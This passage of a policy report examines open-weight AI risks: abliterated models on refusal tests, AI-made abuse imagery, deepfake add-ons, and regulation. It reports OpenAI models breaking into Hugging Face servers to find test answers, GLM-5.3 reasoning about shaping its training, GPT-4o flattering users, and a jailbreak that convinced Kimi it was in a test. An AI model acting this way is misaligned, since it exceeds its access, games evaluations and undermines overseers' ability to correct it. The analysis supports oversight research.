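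This is a very strict rule. If 300 of the requests concerned mass-casualty attacks and a model had a 1-in-200 chance of answering each one completely, it would have a 78% chance of failing (1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 0.78). The failure rate of three in five therefore doesn't mean that most models usually help terrorists. Models gave usable answers less than 2% of the time when the user claimed to be a terrorist and 16.9% of the time when the user claimed to be a researcher, which suggests that many refusals depend more on the user's stated purpose than on what the answer contains.

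CBS News reports that unaltered open models scored about as well as closed ones. ENTER.CO adds that the big companies' closed models did better on average, though they also had failures. Both can be true, because closed models from smaller companies may bring down the average. The difference between open and closed models was small compared with the effect of abliteration. Llama 3.1 8B, another text-only model, scored 97 as Meta released it and about 3 after abliteration.

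All 13 abliterated models in the October test failed. If each had been as likely to fail as the other models, at about 60%, the chance of all 13 failing would have been only about one in 800. A model edited to stop refusing should do badly on a test of refusals, so the more useful finding is that the edit works so thoroughly on models that score well when their developers release them.

### Evidence that terrorists use them

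Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether a person could use it to carry out an attack. The group also looked for actual use of altered models and found one clear case, a self-described National Socialist who had turned an altered open model into an extremist chatbot and was selling access for $14.88. It found no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using these models.

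In January 2026, the Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* described a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who had allegedly asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives. The user may have been boasting, and the AI could have been almost any model.

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI helped someone plan or carry out terrorism or other mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The published summary doesn't include the number of cases that involved open models, or an estimate of how many of the deaths would have happened without AI. NPR reports that people have used popular hosted chatbots to plan mass violence, so at least some of this harm doesn't depend on downloadable weights.

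Investigators are more likely to learn about an attacker's use of a hosted chatbot than of a model run at home. The company that hosts the chatbot may have a record of what the attacker asked, whereas someone who runs a model at home may leave no record outside that computer. The lack of known cases involving altered models is some evidence against widespread terrorist use of them, but it can't rule out a small number of serious cases.

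### Abuse images and videos

There is much more evidence of actual harm from image and video generators. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, found 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The charity first reported the 2025 figure as 3,440 in *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (January 2026).

The total for images and videos together grew much more slowly, by 14% (Desmarais, 2026, *Infinite violations*). The Internet Watch Foundation's annual statistics page, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, lists 15,036 items for 2024 and 2025 combined, 8,029 of them from 2025. About 7,000 were therefore from 2024, almost all of them still images. The table combines these figures with the half-year count in The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

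| AI-made material found by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | about 7,000 | just over 4,500 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | not in this count |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | not in this count |

The number of still images fell by about a third in 2025 while the number of videos rose. The charity's analysts think some people may have switched from making pictures to making videos. The unusually low image count in 2025 makes the increase in 2026 look larger. The charity made headlines in 2026 when it found 40% more images in six months than in all of 2025. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be about 12,600 images. That would be a large increase over either earlier year, at 2.8 times the total for 2025 and 1.8 times the total for 2024.

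These counts cover only what the charity found and assessed. They depend partly on where its analysts searched and what the public reported. Because a single report can contain a large collection, a few such reports could change a year's total considerably. Reports contained an average of about 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

The analysts record an item as AI-made only if its source or metadata indicates this. As generators improve, the analysts may count more of their output as ordinary photographs. The charity also can't see material that people keep offline or share through encrypted networks. Its count of AI-made material is therefore probably too low, and the error may be growing.

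Reports from children depend less on where analysts search. By the time of the half-year figures, Report Remove, a British service that helps get intimate pictures taken down, had received 420 reports from children about images they believed were faked or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of this rise may be because more children know about the service. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) cites a far higher, survey-based figure from a study of 11 countries by UNICEF, Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT, in which at least 1.2 million children said that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes within a year.

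### How much of it comes from open models

None of these figures shows what share of the material people made with open models. But the charity calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for people who make it, because they run privately and without moderation. Its analysts have seen users of dark-web forums warn each other against hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, fearing that a company could keep records and identify them. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use such services. In December 2025, analysts found 202 customised models available for download on one forum.

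This is good evidence about the people on those forums, who care a lot about anonymity, but it may not apply to a teenager who uses an app to make a fake picture of a classmate. The app itself may or may not use an open model, since the company behind it can run one on its own servers.

The timing of the rise in videos also points to open models, though less firmly. Several open video generators came out in 2025, and the charity says their release may have contributed to the increase. But the charity doesn't record which generator made each video, and closed generators were improving at the same time.

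To make a better estimate, analysts would need to record the generator whenever the metadata identifies it, and publish the number of cases in which they couldn't tell. Even then, the known cases might not be typical, because people can remove this metadata, as the charity notes.

### Downloadable models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the models that creators had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share customised image generators. They found 34,439, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total since November 2022. The creators had made at least 80% of these models with LoRA, and many said they had used as few as 20 pictures of the person. One tutorial advertised training in as little as 15 minutes.

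Uploading was fairly concentrated. The models came from 2,804 accounts, which uploaded an average of 12 each, but one account uploaded 975 and almost half uploaded only one. Removing the busiest accounts might therefore slow the supply of new models.

The tag doesn't show how people used the models. For ethical reasons, the team didn't generate any pictures, and someone who downloads a model may make no pictures with it or thousands. About 14.5% of the models had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2% had the tag "nude". Civitai forbade sexual images of real people, so creators had a reason to avoid explicit tags. The word "celebrity" is also misleading, since one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

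Hawkins and colleagues checked the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two open generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out variants with very few downloads.

| Generator and site | Variants checked | Made to depict a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 0.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 11% |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 14.5% |
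| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 35% |

Of the variants made to depict real people, 96% depicted women. None of the descriptions that the team examined mentioned the person's consent.

The share was much higher on Civitai than on Hugging Face for both generators, so it depends on the site as well as the model. The sites have different users and rules. The comparison isn't exact because on Civitai the team counted only LoRA add-ons, the usual way to make a model of a particular person.

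The release of Flux in August 2024 suggests that a new open model can add marginal risk even when an older one already allows the same harm, at least if the new model is better or easier to customise. Stable Diffusion had been available for two years, and people could already use it to depict a real person. Yet uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped the month Flux was released, and they reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44.3% of new Flux add-ons on the site were for depicting real people. The timing alone doesn't prove that Flux caused the whole increase, and the data stop in December 2024, so they don't show what the sites host now.

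### Grok and harm through a closed service

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a useful comparison because its users didn't need to download anything. Around the start of 2026, people used it to make sexualised pictures of women and children without their consent. Copyleaks, which sells tools for detecting AI-made content, estimated in December that Grok was producing roughly one non-consensual sexualised image per minute, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026).

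Copyleaks' estimate can't be compared directly with the IWF's count of 8,029 items for 2025, because it covers sexualised images of people of any age produced by one service, while the IWF counted material that met the legal definition of child sexual abuse. But the Grok case does show that large-scale abuse doesn't require open weights. A convenient service with weak safeguards may attract people who would never install an image generator.

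Openness made more difference to how a company could respond. In mid-January, after public criticism and a new investigation by California's attorney general, xAI announced that it would stop users from making pictures of people in minimal clothing. It could apply the restriction to every user at once, which Stability AI can't do for copies of Stable Diffusion. CBS News gives no figures from after the change, so its article doesn't show how well the restriction worked or how many people moved to other tools.

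A closed service that produces abusive images faster than an open generator can still produce fewer in total if its owner stops it. Suppose a closed service produces 1,440 abusive images a day for 30 days before its owner stops it completely, for a total of 43,200. If people use an open generator to make 100 a day and nobody can stop them, the open generator will have produced more after 432 days. If the owner never fixes the closed service, its total will remain far higher.

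Open and hosted models may also suit different people. The forum users the IWF describes avoid hosted services because they fear being identified, so better safeguards on Grok will do little to stop them. Someone who acts on impulse may give up when a familiar chatbot refuses. Closing or restricting open generators would mainly have affected the forum users, but they already have copies.

### Counting beneficial use

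None of these counts measures benefit, although some give an idea of how much other use there is. When Hawkins and colleagues wrote their study, the two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion had about 5 million downloads a month between them on Hugging Face. About 84% of the 15,349 variants the team checked were neither explicitly sexual nor made to depict a real person. The team judged the variants by their names and descriptions, so this shows that abuse is not the main declared purpose of most customised generators, but it doesn't prove that the variants were useful or even harmless.

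Sexual variants made up 4.6% of the Stable Diffusion models the team checked on Hugging Face, but 9.3% of the downloads. Many of these variants don't depict real people, so they aren't necessarily abusive.

Even removing a model's refusals can have a legitimate purpose. Hugging Face told CBS News that an abliterated model isn't necessarily harmful, and pointed out that closed models had refused to help it investigate the attack on its servers. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that models without safeguards can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. But SC Media notes that some security companies prefer to fine-tune an existing model for this work, so they may not need an abliterated one.

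Research is the easiest benefit to see. Zhang and colleagues needed open weights to trace the effect of blank pictures to the model itself, and Ding and colleagues needed them to train safer vision-language models. A count of such papers would measure research activity more than benefit, since many findings never reach the people who use the models.

Medical, accessibility and local-language uses are harder to assess. Download counts would miss any model that a hospital adapts for its own patients and never publishes, and, as with altered models, one download might serve thousands of people or nobody. A study that followed a sample of clinics, or of blind people who use a model to describe their surroundings, would be more informative. It could record how often the model helped, how often it made a harmful mistake and whether a closed service would have done as well. The last comparison is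 necessary because a benefit that people could get just as easily from a hosted model isn't a benefit of open release.

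## Cases where outsiders found a fault, and who could fix it

Outsiders have found faults in AI systems by searching training data, typing prompts and reading a model's written reasoning. In most of these cases, someone else had to fix the fault. The best-documented multimodal case began in a training dataset, and the problem continued after the dataset was fixed because people kept using models trained on the old version.

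### Abuse pictures in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public index of links to about 5.8 billion captioned pictures, which the non-profit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) published in 2022. LAION took the links and captions from web pages archived by Common Crawl, an American non-profit, and developers then used the links to download the pictures. Stability AI helped pay for the dataset and used it to train early versions of Stable Diffusion.

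When LAION released the index, it warned that nobody had curated it, and argued that publishing it would let people investigate dangers that might otherwise go unnoticed. People did find such dangers, but slowly. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, public chats show that LAION's leaders knew in 2021 that they might be collecting child sexual abuse material. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been pointing out some of the images on forums since April 2023. Having many people examine the index was not enough until one of them searched it systematically.

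That search was the work of David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods:

1. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, turns a picture into a fingerprint that changes little if someone resizes the picture. Thiel compared these fingerprints with lists of known abuse images. In one part of the dataset, this gave 27 matches.
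2. For each match, a nearest-neighbour search looked for the most similar pictures in the dataset. According to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, the 27 matches led to 2,773 results.
3. Exact file fingerprints and image classifiers picked out further candidates.
4. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could, so the researchers never had to view the pictures.

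Thiel found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The search required access to the training data but not to any of the models. If a company had kept the same dataset private, nobody outside the company could have searched it.

The total in the whole dataset is less certain. Thiel's team examined about 32 million entries and thought 1,008 was probably "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). LAION (2024) later compared the full dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints of known or suspected abuse material and found only 2,236 matching links, including all 1,008. Thiel's count doesn't scale up in proportion to the full dataset, which would give about 183,000 such pictures, probably because the search concentrated on the entries most likely to be abusive.

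LAION calls 2,236 links an upper limit because many of them were probably dead. But the limit applies only to material that child-protection organisations already knew about, since a fingerprint list can't identify an abuse picture that nobody has reported.

### Repairing the dataset

Thiel's team reported the image URLs to the Canadian centre and to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. LAION says it first heard about the findings from Bloomberg, one day before Stanford published them, although Stanford had known for weeks or months.

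Telling child-protection organisations first made sense, because LAION could remove links from its index but could not take the pictures off the web. But this did not justify leaving LAION out, since an earlier private warning would have let it withdraw the index sooner.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. Deleting only the 2,236 suspect links would have let anyone with the old index find them by comparing the two versions. LAION therefore also removed about 65 million entries that a classifier had rated very likely to be unsafe and whose captions had triggered a keyword filter, so that only about one in every 29,000 deleted entries was a suspect link. A stricter version left out 176 million entries, including most adult sexual content.

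LAION urged everyone with an old copy to delete it or clean it using the new index, but had no way to make them do so. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that no central authority holds the pictures in a dataset like this, so it is hard to clean every copy or stop people from sharing them.

The case may also have made later faults harder to find. Stability AI said that it trained early Stable Diffusion on LAION's data, but its 2024 description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 mentions only a wide variety of synthetic and filtered public data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) suggests that scrutiny of LAION and AI companies may have made developers more secretive. Outsiders cannot investigate hidden training data in this way, whether or not the data are clean.

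### What happened to Stable Diffusion 1.5

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". The most important was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for making explicit images.

Runway, a New York company, had published that version on Hugging Face. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Runway why it was still available, and the company removed it a few days later, on 29 August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained.

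The removal had little lasting effect on supply. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is a re-upload on Hugging Face, and its fingerprint shows that the file is identical to Runway's. Comfy-Org says the copy is for purposes such as testing old models. In May 2025, nine months after the removal, Hawkins and colleagues reported that the base model of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more than 3 million downloads a month on the site. In December 2025, Creţu and colleagues still chose the 1.x design for their filtering experiments because it was popular with people who make abuse images.

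Stable Diffusion 2.0, a filtered model, came out in November 2022, so people could have switched to it. But *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that the 1.x models became the main tools for making sexual images of people without their consent.

Removing the abuse pictures before training might not have made Stable Diffusion 1.5 much safer. The 1,008 confirmed pictures were about one in every 5.8 million entries in the dataset. According to Thiel's report, they probably influenced the model, though not necessarily drastically, because a generator can combine what it has learned separately about children and about sex. The cleaned dataset mainly keeps developers from collecting and training on pictures of real victims, which is worth doing in itself.

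Customised generators have also stayed available after a platform banned them. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models that depict real people. Its users organised to save them, and 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. In *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the newsletter Transformer reports that it sent Hugging Face links to such models and that the company removed some but not all of them.

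### Mindgard's report on Kimi

In July 2026, the security company Mindgard bypassed the safeguards of two of Moonshot AI's multimodal models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a Mindgard researcher interfered with the instructions that govern Kimi's answers and convinced the model that it was in a test environment. Mindgard used only written instructions, so the case provides no evidence about attacks that use images.

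Kimi K2.6 then gave information about terrorism, cyberattacks, assassinations and biological weapons. It also offered help with dangerous subjects that the researcher had not raised, which worried Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, more than the jailbreak itself. The model kept some limits; for example, it would explain how to build a bomb but not how to plan a bombing. It then set up a second assistant with fewer restrictions, which gave more detailed answers. The process took a week.

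Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it benefits from alarming findings. The news reports also don't mention any expert check of whether the model's advice would work, which matters a great deal for biological weapons.

Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, according to the BBC's account in *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (bdnews24, 2026). It published its findings on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked it for comment that month, then began an internal review and said it was in discussion with Mindgard. CBS News reported that Mindgard had not heard back, but the BBC's more specific account describes an email that Moonshot sent.

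In that email, Moonshot said its models had a "high refusal rate" for such requests in its own tests. This is consistent with Mindgard's finding, because a model could refuse 99% of dangerous requests that people make directly and still comply after a specialist spends a week trying to get past its refusals.

Timing limited what Moonshot could do. Kimi K2.6 had been out for 14 weeks when Mindgard sent its first email. The weights of Kimi K3 were due by that day, according to UK AISI / CAISI, so Moonshot would have had to postpone their release immediately to fix the fault beforehand.

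Moonshot can still improve its own service and train later models to resist this kind of attack, but other companies also host Kimi. *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.6 now available on Workers AI* (2026) announced that Cloudflare was offering the model on the day of its release. A filter on Moonshot's service won't protect Cloudflare's customers, so each host has to make its own changes.

The jailbreak mainly concerns businesses that have built products on Kimi, since a customer could try it on their chatbots.

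### Reading GLM-5.3's reasoning

Apollo Research looked for a different kind of fault in GLM-5.3, an open-weight text model from Z.AI. Its October 2026 study, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its behaviour during training would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed Z.AI wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could also protect bad goals. For example, a model might behave well during training so that its developer would see nothing to correct.

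The evidence was the text the model writes before it answers. Anyone who runs an open model can read all of it, while companies with closed models often show users only a summary. The text is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer, so a worrying passage justifies more tests but doesn't prove that the model has a hidden aim.

OpenAI has described related reasoning in one of its own experimental models. In some tests, a model can recognise that someone is testing its alignment but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following dangerous instructions. Some of OpenAI's examples came from running Apollo's tests. The model was internal, so the public learned about this only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

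Z.AI could change how it trains its next model, but that would not affect copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have. Outsiders could fine-tune their own copies to discourage such reasoning, but the model might just stop writing the reasoning down, which would make the problem harder to detect without solving it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to investigate after closed models had blocked the work. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the details.

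The attackers uploaded a dataset that ran commands on the machine processing it, and from there reached other parts of the system. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Investigators then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the logs to closed models, which CBS News names as Claude Opus and Fable. But the logs contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

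Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model there also kept the attack data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. The logs were text, so the case doesn't show how well an open model would help with images or sound.

Hugging Face repaired its own servers by closing the route the attackers had used, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the exposed credentials. It could not repair the closed models' safeguards, and could only pass on its experience to their providers. The company advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack, but said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

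Hugging Face also didn't know which model had attacked it when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the break-in had happened during an evaluation of its own models. The models had been looking for the answers to the test, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. An outsider had detected the harm, but explaining the models' behavior required OpenAI's cooperation. By 29 July, OpenAI was working with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, on an outside assessment.

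### GPT-4o and gpt-oss

OpenAI reversed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o for every user at once because the model had flattered users and encouraged self-harm. GPT-4o is multimodal, but these faults appeared in its conversations with users.

Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two text-only open models. Nobody could reverse that release. By early 2026, people were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. It did not have the fault that led to the GPT-4o reversal, but if it had, OpenAI could have replaced the files on Hugging Face but not the copies people had already downloaded.

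Withdrawing a faulty closed model also makes it harder for outsiders to study. OpenAI did not publish the weights of the GPT-4o update it withdrew, so outsiders can't examine them to find the cause of the flattery. A faulty open model remains available both to people it might harm and to people who want to study it.

### What the weights add to questioning

None of the outsiders in these cases had to examine or change a model's weights to find the fault. Weights are more useful for working out where a fault comes from, which can suggest how to repair it.

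Lee and colleagues studied how visual training weakens a model's refusals. They could have found the loss of safety just by questioning the model, but they needed the weights to trace part of it to particular layers. When they froze other layers as a check, they found that the layers that had changed most were not the most important.

Such a check is easy to leave out, and a later experiment shows why it matters. Anthropic had used steering to make a model less likely to recognise that it was being tested, to see whether it would then behave worse. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on GLM-5, an open-weight text model. Smith reports the result in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary.

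The team steered the model with the average difference between its internal vectors for pairs of contrasting texts. They also made control vectors from pairs unrelated to testing, such as descriptions of where someone had put a book. These control vectors changed the model's rate of blackmail as much as the vectors about testing did.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model blackmails someone in 10% of trials, and in 25% after researchers suppress its awareness of being tested. If adding a vector about books also raises the rate to 25%, the increase may come from disturbing the model in any direction, and it would be weaker evidence that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Because GLM-5's weights are public, a team outside Z.AI could run this check. Other teams can now repeat it, which is important because the result so far rests on one summary.

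Access to the weights also helps when prompting a model to reveal a fault would be illegal. A tester generally can't lawfully make child sexual abuse images to find out whether someone has customised a generator to produce them. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) and *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) assess the customised model without producing any images. If such methods prove reliable, a site like Hugging Face could check an add-on before anyone downloads it, but this would not help with add-ons that people exchange privately.

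### How outsiders report faults

Thiel informed two child-protection organisations, and Mindgard emailed the developer. Neither had an established system for sending the report to everyone affected.

Computer security has had systems for reporting flaws for decades, and some of them have begun to cover AI. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that publicises software flaws, issued a note called *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. It described two ways to get around the safeguards on several companies' services. When companies share a weakness, one public note takes less work than a separate report to each, and it also warns companies whose services the finder never tested.

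Public databases also record AI flaws. AVID (2026), for example, includes an automated test of Kimi-K2-Instruct, an earlier text-only model from Moonshot. The model passed 100 of 256 attempts to get around its safeguards, or 39%. The record names both Moonshot, the developer, and Together AI, the host at the time. Naming both helps because a host can add or leave out its own protections. However, only people who look for a database entry will see it.

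A report of a fault in an open model may need to reach its developer, several hosting companies and thousands of people who have published altered versions. Casper and colleagues list incident reporting among the non-technical measures for managing the risks of open models, citing proposals by Longpre and others. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept reports about a wide range of faults, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected.

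Such a system would have helped LAION, which could have received a private warning when Stanford first confirmed the abuse images. It might have helped less with Kimi, since Moonshot received the warning emails in July and could have ignored a standard form too. But a coordinator could at least have alerted Cloudflare and other hosts while Moonshot was silent.

Keeping a fault secret until it is fixed is also less useful for open models. A tester who finds a fault in a hosted model can wait until the company has fixed it and then publish with little risk, but some copies of an open model will still have the fault whenever the tester publishes. Waiting gives hosts and businesses time to act, but it also keeps private users from learning that their copies are unsafe.

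Longpre and colleagues also propose a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith and follow agreed rules. This matters most for hosted models, because testing safeguards can look like an attack and the provider can close the tester's account. People can keep testing a downloaded model without an account.

But a company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal law, so Thiel's team matched image fingerprints instead of viewing the pictures, and Creţu and colleagues tested image generators with a harmless substitute. Only a government can authorise more direct tests for this kind of material.

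### The cases compared

The table lists who found each fault and who was able to repair it.

| Case | Multimodal? | Finder | Access the finder used | Who could fix it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | Yes, pictures and captions | Thiel | Public training data | LAION | Cleaned version after eight months, but old copies remained |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes, image generator | Thiel | Public training data | Runway and hosting sites | Runway removed its copy, but identical ones remained |
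| Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm | Yes, but tested with text | Mindgard | Written instructions | Moonshot and other hosts | Internal review in September 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | No | Apollo Research | The model's written reasoning | Z.AI, in later models | Published warning, with existing copies unchanged |
| Blocked investigation | Text logs only | Hugging Face | Ordinary use of closed models | The models' providers | Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2 |
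| GPT-4o update | Yes, but the fault was in conversation | Outside testers | Ordinary use | OpenAI | Earlier version restored for all users |

These cases are not a fair sample, because they became public when a researcher, company or journalist thought them worth publishing. That favours dramatic faults and slow or unusual responses. If Moonshot had replied to Mindgard in July and fixed its service within a week, the BBC might never have covered the story. The sample also leaves out faults that companies find and repair privately, and searches that found nothing.

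It is impossible to tell from published cases how often outsiders find faults, or whether developers of open models repair them faster than companies with closed ones. A register that recorded every report on the day a tester sent it, along with the developer's reply and the date of any repair, would give a much better answer. For open models, it would also need to record how many hosts installed the repair.

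## Laws, licences and staged release

A rule about open models can apply to the developer, the site that hosts the files, the person who modifies a model or the person who uses it. Rules for developers can affect what goes into a model and how well it is tested, but they do little about copies that other people already have. Rules for hosts, modifiers and users can still work after release if the authorities can find the people who break them.

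The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who it applies to | Problem it could reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Developers and, very rarely, people who fine-tune | Weak testing and secrecy about training data |
| EU ban on systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 | Companies that supply or use such systems | Abuse images from apps and services |
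| UK offence covering child abuse image generators | Passed in April 2026, start date unclear | People who adapt, keep or share them, and hosts that knowingly keep them | Customised abuse models |
| US House chairs' proposals | Not law | Federal contractors and operators of sensitive infrastructure | Hidden faults in Chinese models |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework | Voluntary | Developers and hosting sites | Release of models that tampering makes dangerous |

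### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Vision-language models and large image generators can therefore qualify.

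The developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer from outside the EU must also have a representative there. The Act waives the documentation and representative requirements for open-source models if the developer publishes the weights, architecture and usage information, but it still requires the copyright policy and data summary.

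The waiver makes sense for small developers because outsiders can examine the weights. But outsiders usually can't examine the training data, and a summary is a poor substitute. Thiel found the abuse images in LAION-5B by searching individual entries, which a summary would not have allowed.

The waiver does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add models trained with less compute if they have similar abilities. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. A model that uses 41 billion parameters per token, as Inkling does, would therefore exceed the threshold after training on about 41 trillion tokens.

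The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model isn't as capable as its training suggests. If the Commission rejects this argument, the developer has to test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, although protection against theft does little once anyone can download the weights.

These duties could improve testing before release. The Commission's FAQ says the tests must be adversarial but doesn't mention testing copies that the developer has retrained to stop refusing requests, which is the more useful test for an open model. A threshold based on computing will also probably miss most image generators, which tend to be smaller than big language models but have the clearest record of harm.

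The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as Gemma 3, have until August 2027 to comply.

### When a person who fine-tunes takes on duties

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. They then have to document only their changes and any new training data. If they can't estimate how much computing the original used and the model poses systemic risk, they can use a third of 10^25 operations as the threshold instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

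Almost no attack on a model's safeguards comes close to using a third of the computing that trained the model. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, and their longest attack used about 300 million, roughly 1/1,800 of that number. Reaching a third would have taken about 600 times as many tokens as the attack used. Abliteration needs hardly any computing.

Fine-tuning on fairly small datasets has quickly changed what some open-weight models can do, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The amount of computing used to alter a model is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the alteration is.

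The Commission chose a high threshold to spare the many people who adapt models for ordinary purposes. Paperwork would add little safety when a clinic fine-tunes Gemma, and someone who anonymously publishes a model with its refusals removed is unlikely to complete it anyway. A rule based on whether a change weakened the safeguards would address the problem more directly, but it would oblige many harmless users to run safety tests, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

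### The EU ban on sexual deepfake systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

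A supplier breaks the ban if it intends its system to make the forbidden material. It also breaks the ban if it lacks reasonable safeguards and such output is foreseeable and repeatable without "significant technical modification". A company that uses someone else's system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the material.

How far the ban applies to open image generators could depend on what counts as a "significant technical modification". People commonly customise a generator with a LoRA add-on. If an add-on counts, the original developer is responsible only for what the generator does without one. If it doesn't, few open generators could comply, because current safeguards rarely survive LoRA training.

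The regulation's introduction says that the steps a supplier must take to correct misuse depend on how it released the system, and gives open-source release as an example. This is fair to developers who can't recall their models, but it may make the duty to correct misuse weakest for the systems that are hardest to control.

The ban is easier to apply to a company that runs a "nudify" app on an open generator, since the company controls the app and can filter the pictures it produces. A national authority would usually handle such a case. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office has exclusive powers mainly where the same company or group of companies developed both the model and the system.

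The ban will do less to stop people who make abuse images at home, because the AI Act's rules for users exclude personal, non-professional activity. Those people fall under criminal law instead.

The regulation's ban on systems that make child abuse material does not apply where national law provides a defence, and the introduction says such a defence can cover legitimate tests of whether a system complies. Researchers would still need to check the law in their own country before running such a test.

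### What a licence can do

A developer can also use a licence to set limits that no law requires. Under Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025), people who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there have no rights to the multimodal models. Europeans may still use products that other companies build with these models. In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. Axios reported that Meta was concerned about how data protection law affects training on Europeans' data, not about the AI Act.

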